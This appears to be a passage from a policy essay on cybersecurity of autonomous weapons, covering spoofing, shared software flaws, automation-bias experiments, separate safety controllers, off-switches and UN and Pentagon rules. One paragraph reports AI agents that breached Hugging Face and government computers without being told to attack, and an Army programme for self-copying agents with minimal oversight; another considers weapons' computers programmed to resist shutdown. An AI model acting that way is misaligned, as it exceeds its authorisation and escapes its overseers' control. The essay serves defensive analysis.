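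Attackers have gained more control over other machines. The Viasat intruders disabled modems, and the Stuxnet malware, which Vignard discusses, destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant by making them spin out of control. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so Stuxnet is good evidence that isolation isn't a complete defence. But the attack took a very large effort and its target was a fixed installation, so it is weak evidence of how easily someone could hijack a drone in flight.

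Claims about weapons are harder to assess. The United States disputes Iran's account of how it captured the RQ-170. In 2015, a German trade magazine reported that a German Patriot battery in Turkey had carried out unexplained orders after a hack, but the German defence ministry said it had no evidence of this. Olejnik mentions a Pentagon advisory board's suspicion that attackers had tried to plant malicious parts in critical American weapons, but this remains unconfirmed.

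Ukraine's air force says its electronic warfare sends Russian Shahed drones off course, sometimes into Belarus. This claim is easier to believe because spoofing requires no access to the drone's software. But observers on the ground usually can't tell whether a drone that flew the wrong way was spoofed, jammed or faulty.

Public cases probably understate the problem, because an army that loses control of a weapon has good reason to keep quiet, as does an attacker who wants to reuse the method. Exaggerated claims of success have the opposite effect.

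### One flaw in 500 weapons

Suppose an army has 500 weapons, each with a 1 percent chance of failing during an operation. If the failures are independent, about 5 weapons fail on average, and more than 20 fail less than once in a million operations. Now suppose all 500 run the same program, and there is a 1 percent chance that an enemy has found a flaw that affects them all. The average is still 5, but once in a hundred operations all 500 fail.

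An army that looks only at average failure rates would judge these fleets equally reliable. Peacetime experience would also do little to tell them apart, because an enemy who knows of a flaw can wait to exploit it until it matters most.

Running different software on different weapons can reduce this risk. The army might use five programs, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a flaw, and run each one on 100 weapons.

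| Fleet | Average number that fail | Chance that 100 or more fail | Chance that all 500 fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 weapons that fail independently | 5 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| One program on all 500 | 5 | 1% | 1% |
| Five programs on 100 weapons each | 5 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |

Using five programs instead of one almost eliminates the risk of losing the whole fleet but makes it nearly five times as likely that 100 weapons fail together. This suits an army whose main fear is being left without weapons. It is much less suitable if the main fear is that an enemy will turn the weapons on civilians, because a flaw in any one of the five programs could give the enemy control of 100 weapons, which could kill a great many people.

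The programs are also unlikely to be fully independent. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of a simple missile-interception program, which students had written separately. They ran every version on a million test cases, and in 1,255 of them two or more versions failed together, far more often than if the errors had been independent. Five weapon programs may also run on the same make of computer and share its flaws, and models trained for the same task often make the same mistakes.

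Variety is expensive because the army has to write, test and patch every program. Vignard adds that testing whether different systems work together is difficult and slow, and that algorithms from different suppliers may interact in ways nobody foresaw, perhaps causing a weapon to attack its own side.

A cheaper precaution is to stagger updates, sending each one to a few weapons before the rest. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An army that first sent each update to 25 of its 500 weapons would limit a fault like that to 5 percent of the fleet. Staggering works well against accidents but less well against attackers, who can program malicious code to do nothing until the whole fleet has it.

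### AI systems that look for flaws

Finding a serious software flaw has traditionally taken skilled people weeks or months, but AI systems can now do much of this work far faster. Vignard describes a 2016 DARPA contest in which machines had to find and patch flaws within seconds. The Pentagon later gave the winning team a contract to look for flaws in military software. In a second DARPA contest, which ended in August 2025, AI systems found 54 of the 70 flaws organisers had planted in widely used open-source software, and patched 43 of them.

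By late 2026, AI agents had also broken into real systems. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* reports that agents with no instruction to attack anything had breached the AI company Hugging Face and Australian government computers. Through its ECHOTRIBBLE programme, the US Army is seeking agents that can enter an enemy network, copy themselves onto nearby computers, disable their targets and delete themselves, all with minimal human oversight. The Army also wants them to work on isolated networks, but there is no public evidence of a working tool.

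None of these cases involved a weapon. Weapon developers also have an advantage over attackers because they can search the source code before the weapon enters service, while an enemy may have to work from a captured copy. However, faster searching does little to shorten the months of testing that a patch for an aircraft or missile may need. If both sides can find a new flaw in an afternoon and the patch takes three months, the enemy has three months to use the flaw. Defenders may therefore gain more from AI that shortens testing than from AI that finds more flaws.

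### A better test of fielded weapons

A short test of an unfinished weapon is weak evidence about the weapons an army uses. A better study would pick fielded weapons at random and give attackers several months with each type. One team would have only a radio, another a captured weapon, and a third the access of an ordinary maintenance worker. The weapons' operators wouldn't know when an attack was coming, so the study could also measure how long they took to notice it.

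The results should distinguish between reading a weapon's data, disabling it, changing where it goes and changing what it attacks. If attackers often disabled weapons but never redirected them, poor security would mainly be a military problem. The case against delegation would be much stronger if attackers could redirect one weapon and then use the same method on the rest of the fleet.

The Pentagon may find such a study hard to staff. DOT&E reported in its 2023 assessment that the military's red teams were understaffed and had lost many experienced members. In May 2025, the defence secretary ordered DOT&E to cut its own workforce, according to GAO (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" of weapon systems.

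Outsiders would also need to see the results. DOT&E classifies its reports on individual commands. POGO, a watchdog group, found that the Pentagon, citing operational security, had removed the links to DOT&E's public annual reports. The Pentagon could publish how many types of weapon the attackers had redirected, and by which route, without naming the weapons. GAO also left out the names of weapons when it described the earlier tests.

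## Whether human approval and agreed limits would contain an attack

Requiring a person to approve each attack, or restricting where, for how long and how often a weapon may attack, might still limit the damage if an enemy fools or takes over the weapon's software. Human approval fails if the enemy's interference also corrupts what that person sees on the display, and the restrictions fail if it also corrupts them.

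### What the approver can see

A person with a separate view of the target can catch errors that the software can't. If a printed pattern makes a model label a truck as a tank, someone watching the plain video will probably see a truck with a strange pattern on it. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time. Project Maven's software did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent of the time in snow.

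An approver who sees only a label, a set of coordinates and a confidence score has nothing to check the software's answer against. The same is true of a commander who reads a recommendation based on poisoned data without seeing the reports behind it.

An attacker inside the software may also be able to falsify what the approver sees. The Stuxnet malware recorded normal readings at the Iranian plant and replayed them to the operators while it damaged the centrifuges. Malicious code on a drone could send its pilot old video in the same way.

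| Attack | Approver with plain video and a separate position fix | Approver who sees only the software's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pattern makes the model call a truck a tank | Probably notices | Sees "tank" |
| A realistic decoy | Probably fooled | Fooled |
| False satellite signals move the reported position | May notice that the two positions differ | Sees a target inside the permitted area |
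| Someone hijacks the operator's terminal | The attacker gives the approval | The attacker gives the approval |
| Malicious code skips the approval step | Nobody asks for approval | Nobody asks for approval |

Human approval therefore helps most against evasion attacks. It helps much less against someone who has broken into the weapon or the control station, unless the approval works through separate hardware.

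### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students perform a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was usually right, but the students knew the instruments were always right.

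When the computer failed to point out a problem, the students who relied on it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without the computer. When the computer recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time. If people approving drone strikes behaved the same way and an enemy's trick made 5 percent of proposed targets wrong, approval would reduce the share of wrong attacks only to about 3 percent.

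People seem to check reliable machines least. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers fly a simulator while software monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers noticed 82 percent of the software's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33 percent when its reliability stayed constant. They did much better when watching the gauges was their only task. An enemy who leaves a backdoor inactive for months gives the operators a long run of good results first, which is close to the condition in which the volunteers missed the most failures.

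In a later experiment closer to targeting, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) asked 18 people to match enemy targets with friendly units in a command simulation, using software that was right 60 or 80 percent of the time. When the software was right 80 percent of the time, its wrong advice did more damage if it recommended a decision than if it only organised the information. This suggests an approver might catch more errors if the display showed the evidence first and the software's recommendation afterwards.

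Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested whether a robot's advice would change people's decisions to kill. In two experiments, more than 500 people controlled a simulated armed drone. Each saw a rapid series of aerial images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which kind an unmarked image was and decide whether to fire. The robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, most people changed their decision. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, which is what guessing would give.

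The task made it easy to defer to the machine, since participants had only a fleeting memory to rely on. An approver who can replay the video has much better evidence, so the rate of reversals probably doesn't apply to a control station. The result still shows that asking for a person's judgement first is not enough if the person can revise it after seeing the machine's output.

Experience with AI also affects how much people trust its advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore lead approvers to trust AI advice too much.

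Most of the people in these studies were civilians, and no lives depended on their answers. Soldiers may be more careful, although the trained Patriot crews of 2003 still trusted their system too much. None of the experiments included an enemy who chose when the system failed.

An army could measure how often human approvers catch wrong targets by borrowing a method from airport security, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to test whether screeners notice them. A control station could occasionally propose a false target with the firing command disconnected. If approvers catch a share c of the false targets and the software proposes wrong targets at a rate e, wrong attacks occur at a rate of about e(1 − c). Regular tests would also give approvers a reason to keep checking, but the tests would have to include the subtle errors an enemy would try to cause.

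### Time for each decision

Many of the governments and campaigners at a Geneva meeting on military AI worried that the technology leaves less time for informed human judgement, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. Their concern fits the experiment in which volunteers watched the gauges well only when they had nothing else to do.

In 2024 the magazine +972 quoted an unnamed Israeli intelligence officer who said he spent about 20 seconds checking each person that an AI system called Lavender proposed as a target. According to the magazine, the check often established only that the target was male, although officers knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts examine each target independently. The account depends on anonymous sources, but if it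 is accurate, such a check would catch almost none of the errors that poisoned data could cause.

Armies can allow more time for each check by hiring more approvers. Suppose 500 weapons each find one target in an hour. If a proper check takes two minutes, the army needs 17 people working without a break, but if it allows only 20 seconds, it needs three. Commanders who delegate to save labour will be tempted to use three.

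More time doesn't guarantee a correct decision. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Their error was the opposite of automation bias. Supporters of delegation can fairly point out that a human check adds errors as well as removing them.

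### A ceiling on the damage

Limits on use work even if nobody notices a problem. If each of 500 compromised weapons can attack only once, the enemy gets at most 500 attacks. Whether that is tolerable depends mostly on where the weapons are. Along an empty stretch of front, the attacks might waste the whole fleet and kill nobody, but in a city they would be a massacre. A limit on the number of attacks therefore gives little protection without a limit on the area.

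The simplest limit on area is how far the weapon can fly. A drone with speed v and a battery that lasts for time t can reach an area of at most π(vt)². At 20 metres a second, ten minutes of battery gives a radius of 12 kilometres and an area of about 450 square kilometres. Halving the battery life reduces the area to about 113 square kilometres. Even an attacker with full control of the software can't extend the drone's maximum range without a tailwind.

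But long-range weapons need a lot of fuel. A weapon that can fly 200 kilometres can reach about 126,000 square kilometres, which is larger than Bulgaria. The army has to rely on a map and a position fix to confine it to a small part of that area, and an enemy can falsify both.

An army can also limit how many weapons are active at once. If it keeps 450 of the 500 on the ground until the first 50 have reported back, an undetected attack can affect only those 50. The precaution fails if the attacker waits for a larger launch, and it weakens an army that needs to launch many weapons at once.

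### Keeping the limit out of the attacker's reach

A limit that exists only in the weapon's main program gives no protection against someone who can rewrite that program. An enemy can also defeat restrictions on the type of target without changing any code. A rule that a weapon may attack only tanks, for example, depends on the model recognising tanks, so it fails if the enemy fools the model.

A separate safety controller can reduce this problem. It is a small computer that does nothing except decide whether the warhead may arm, and it might work as follows:

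1. Before launch, the crew load the permitted area, the end time and the number of attacks into the controller by cable, and then lock its memory.
2. During the flight, the controller uses its own clock and its own position sensor.
3. When the main computer wants to attack, it asks the controller to arm the warhead.
4. The controller checks the request against the limits. If the weapon is outside the area or out of time, it leaves the firing circuit open.

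A program this simple might be a few hundred lines long, so reviewers can read all of it. The controller needs no radio or updates during the mission, so an attacker has few ways to break into it. But if it gets its position from the same satellite receiver as the main computer, one spoofing attack can give both a false position. A malicious maintenance worker could also load the wrong area before launch. The controller can't prevent an attack on an ambulance inside the permitted area, because it can't identify targets. It could stop the weapon from crashing into something only by cutting the engine in time.

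Russell's proposal to separate the onboard processor from the firing circuit applies the same idea to human approval. Many American nuclear weapons have coded locks, called permissive action links, that prevent arming until someone enters the right code. A drone could likewise carry a separate receiver that closes the firing circuit only when an authenticated message arrives from the operator. Changing the targeting software would then not remove the approval step, but jamming that blocked the message would also stop the drone from firing.

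States have already agreed on physical limits for landmines, which also act without an operator. Under a 1996 protocol, at least 90 percent of the anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from a distance must self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that makes it inoperable when a component such as the battery runs down. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. If 10 percent of mines fail to self-destruct and the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup can fail at most 1 percent of the time, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

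The protocol sets failure rates that engineers can test, and a dead battery disables a weapon even if someone has tampered with its software. Weapons that fly for a few minutes would need a much shorter time limit than 120 days, but states could write the rule in the same form.

### Off-switches

A remote off-switch can stop a compromised fleet before it reaches any agreed limit. But an enemy could also disable the fleet by forging the shutdown command, which makes the switch an attractive target. A fleet-wide switch could give attackers the kind of access to weapons that the Viasat intruders had to modems.

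Designers have to decide what a weapon does when it loses radio contact. If it keeps going until it receives a stop command, it can continue its mission despite jamming, but an enemy who has corrupted it can jam the radio to keep its owners from stopping it. If it keeps going only while it receives regular permission, jamming shuts it down. This protects bystanders, but the army gives up what supporters of onboard autonomy claim as its main advantage, the ability to operate without a radio link.

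A compromise is to load a time limit before launch, so that the permission expires by itself. A short limit is enough for a drone that flies for ten minutes, but a loitering weapon would need either a long limit or a link to renew the permission.

Like the other limits, the off-switch should be outside the software it is meant to stop. Space rockets in the United States carry a flight termination system that is separate from the guidance computer and can destroy the rocket if it leaves its planned corridor. But on the first flight of SpaceX's Starship in April 2023, the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up after the system's charges fired. An army that relies on an off-switch should test it on weapons in flight, including ones whose main computer has been programmed to resist it.

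Giving each weapon its own key can reduce the damage from a forged stop command, because a thief who steals one key can stop only one weapon. Stopping the whole fleet can require two people at different sites to approve the command, although this makes a genuine emergency stop slower. The safest way to shut down a weapon depends on the weapon and where it is. A drone over open ground can land or crash, while one over a city might do less harm by disarming its warhead and flying on to an empty area.

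### What states have accepted

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, including mines and blinding lasers. In 2016 its members decided to set up a group of governmental experts (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles.

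Under principle (f), states should consider physical security, protection against hacking and data spoofing, and the risks of proliferation and of acquisition by terrorist groups when they develop or acquire such weapons. The principle therefore covers both the copying argument and the manipulation argument. But it sets no standard beyond considering these things, so a state that considers the risk of hacking and accepts it has complied.

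The group's later drafts contain much more about limits and less about security. The *Rolling text* on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS, 18 December 2025) would have states limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself. It also calls for weapons that people can deactivate in time, or that destroy or disable themselves. Because the draft joins these options with "and/or", a weapon without a datalink could comply by having a timer.

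The December draft has no clause on hacking or theft. The closest provision would keep a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. This would restrain a system that learns during a mission, but it doesn't clearly cover a change made by a hacker, because that change could count as human intervention. The draft also doesn't require the limits to be separate from the software they restrain. Under the draft, states should reduce automation bias "as much as possible", but it includes no method for measuring that bias.

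The same draft contained a paragraph against making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring certain autonomous weapons. It covered only weapons that nobody could use lawfully, so it would not have helped much against the theft of a lawful one. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the September talks, records the chair saying he removed the paragraph because states disagreed over whether its wording should sound like a treaty. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Armenia also regretted that the redraft left out the risks of transfer and diversion, in which weapons end up with someone other than the intended user.

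The group adopted its final report by consensus. The official date is 4 September 2026, but the chair had stopped the clock and the talks continued into the next morning. According to the Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the agreed text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, another transcript, the chair lists the main elements as a description of the weapons, existing law, human control and judgement, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. He mentions no clause on hacking or theft. His summary could have left one out, but Armenia's complaint the day before the adoption makes a clause on theft unlikely.

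Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes at the end of the negotiations, and that the final version no longer referred to design and development or to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. These terms would have addressed security indirectly, because a weapon that an outsider can redirect isn't reliable, and investigators need traceable records to tell tampering from a malfunction.

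The adopted report may be more helpful on what counts as an autonomous weapon. In a United Nations transcript from the final evening, the chair states that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The description would therefore seem to cover a weapon whose owners have switched off its autonomous mode. It is less clear whether it also covers a weapon that would become autonomous if someone deleted a line of code.

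The report is not binding. According to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and Washington wanted flexibility on human judgement. Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. If that view prevails, one state could count a 20-second check as control and another could require plain video and a separate firing circuit.

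The CCW's review conference in November 2026 gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) and a second Anews report. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries wanted binding rules, but some objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a treaty straight away.

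States could use the two years to add a security clause, but few seem to be asking for one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) comes closest to doing so. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it warns that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse weapons that target people, and that criminals and terrorists may use them. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

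These rules could help with security indirectly. If states stopped building weapons that recognise people, thieves would have no such military software to steal, although they could still train a public model to do the same thing. Restricting weapons to military objects would also make wrong attacks easier to recognise, because an approver or investigator could assume that a strike on a bus was a mistake or sabotage. However, the restriction wouldn't stop a compromised weapon from carrying out such a strike.

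### The Pentagon's security rules

US Directive 3000.09 goes further than the UN drafts. The version of January 2023 requires tests that give the military enough confidence that its autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons:

- work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures;
- finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask the operator;
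- are robust enough to make it unlikely that they attack the wrong thing or that "unauthorized parties" gain control, and to limit the consequences if they do.

Designers must include safety features, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that interference with the weapon could cause. The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's principles for AI, which call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

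Under a rule that addresses jamming, an uncrewed semi-autonomous weapon that loses its link must not choose targets that an operator hasn't selected. A drone like the Kolibri 10, which finishes an attack on a target the pilot has marked, could comply. A drone that searches for its own targets after losing contact would count as autonomous, and most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before they enter service. The deputy secretary can waive this review when there is an urgent military need.

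On paper, these rules address most of the manipulation argument, but the directive leaves officials to interpret words such as "appropriate". It doesn't set a maximum number of attacks that a compromised fleet could carry out, or require the limits to be on separate hardware. The GAO's findings are also a reason for caution, because many of the weapons its auditors examined had weak passwords despite the cybersecurity rules already in force. The directive binds only the US military, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without approval from Congress or other countries.

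### Legal review after an update

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States and Türkiye haven't joined the protocol. The US military reviews its weapons under its own rules, and Türkiye stated on the record in September that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

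Like certification, a legal review covers only one version of a weapon, but the weapon's targeting model may change several times a year. The December draft would have states review any change that significantly affects how a weapon chooses targets or what effects it has. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that observers at an online consultation in January 2026 raised concerns about continuously updated AI and about the word "significantly". By September the chair had replaced "substantially" with "material" because he found "substantially" ambiguous. Peru wanted to keep the reviews, including those of substantive modifications.

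However it is worded, a rule that requires review only for significant software changes is hard to apply, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Retraining may alter all 25 million weights in a model and leave its behaviour almost the same, but changing one coordinate on a map can move an attack into a town. Engineers would have to test an update before they could tell whether it is significant enough to need a review.

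The 2023 directive sets workable rules for changes to a weapon. After the initial operational tests, any further change must be tested to check that the critical safety features still work, with automated tests where possible. If a new variant's algorithms, mission, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version, the earlier senior approval no longer covers it. An army could divide legal review in the same way. Lawyers would approve a list of target classes, areas and maximum error rates, and engineers could then install any update that stayed within those limits. The lawyers would have to review any change to the list.

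Security patches are the hardest case, because waiting for a review leaves a known flaw open, while skipping the review means installing an update that nobody has examined. The army can avoid this choice by taking the weapon out of service until the review is finished, but it may not be willing to do that during a war.

Legal review also wasn't designed to judge security. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on Article 36 accepts that a state need not foresee every misuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon. A drone that is lawful when it works correctly could therefore pass even if it is easy to hack. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) argues for making the draft's review and testing measures binding, but this alone would not require reviewers to try hacking the weapon. Reviewers could include such tests by treating a likely hack as one of the conditions the weapon is expected to face,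 as the directive already does with enemy countermeasures.

### Whether inspectors could verify the rules

If states agreed that every autonomous weapon must stop after one attack and stay within a fixed area, inspectors could check the software with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, and finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible. Each state would deposit the hash of its approved software, and inspectors would compare it with the hash they calculated from the software on a weapon.

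A match shows that the weapon has the deposited software, but not what that software does. Finding that out requires examining the code and the model, which states don't want outsiders to do. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data. A match could also be faked if the weapon's own computer calculates the hash, because malicious code can return the hash of a clean copy that it keeps in storage. Inspectors would therefore have to read the memory directly or trust a security chip.

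Random checks can work well if the software isn't changed to evade them. If a state has altered the software in 50 of its 500 weapons and inspectors examine 20 at random, the chance that they miss all 50 is about 12 percent. But with a day's notice, the state can restore the approved software and reload the altered version after the inspectors leave. Seals on the update port would make this harder, but an army needs the port for security patches.

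In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed recording human control instead of inspecting code. An army would keep a record of each attack, including the video and the operator's decision, and send only the record's hash to an international body. If somebody later questioned the attack, the army would release the record, and the hash would show whether it had been altered. This method keeps tactics secret until there is a reason to reveal them. It can't expose an unrecorded attack, and the record may show that a person pressed a button without showing that they looked at the target.

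Inspectors would find physical features easier to check than software. They can count the warheads on a drone, measure its battery, and see whether the firing circuit goes through a separate controller with locked memory. A state could still rebuild the weapons after an inspection, but modifying 500 circuit boards takes longer than sending 500 software updates and is more likely to leave evidence. Physical features also limit a weapon more reliably when an outsider has taken over its software. For a long-range weapon, though, limits on battery and warhead count still leave a very large area open to attack, and the boundary that narrows this area is still set in software, on a digital map.
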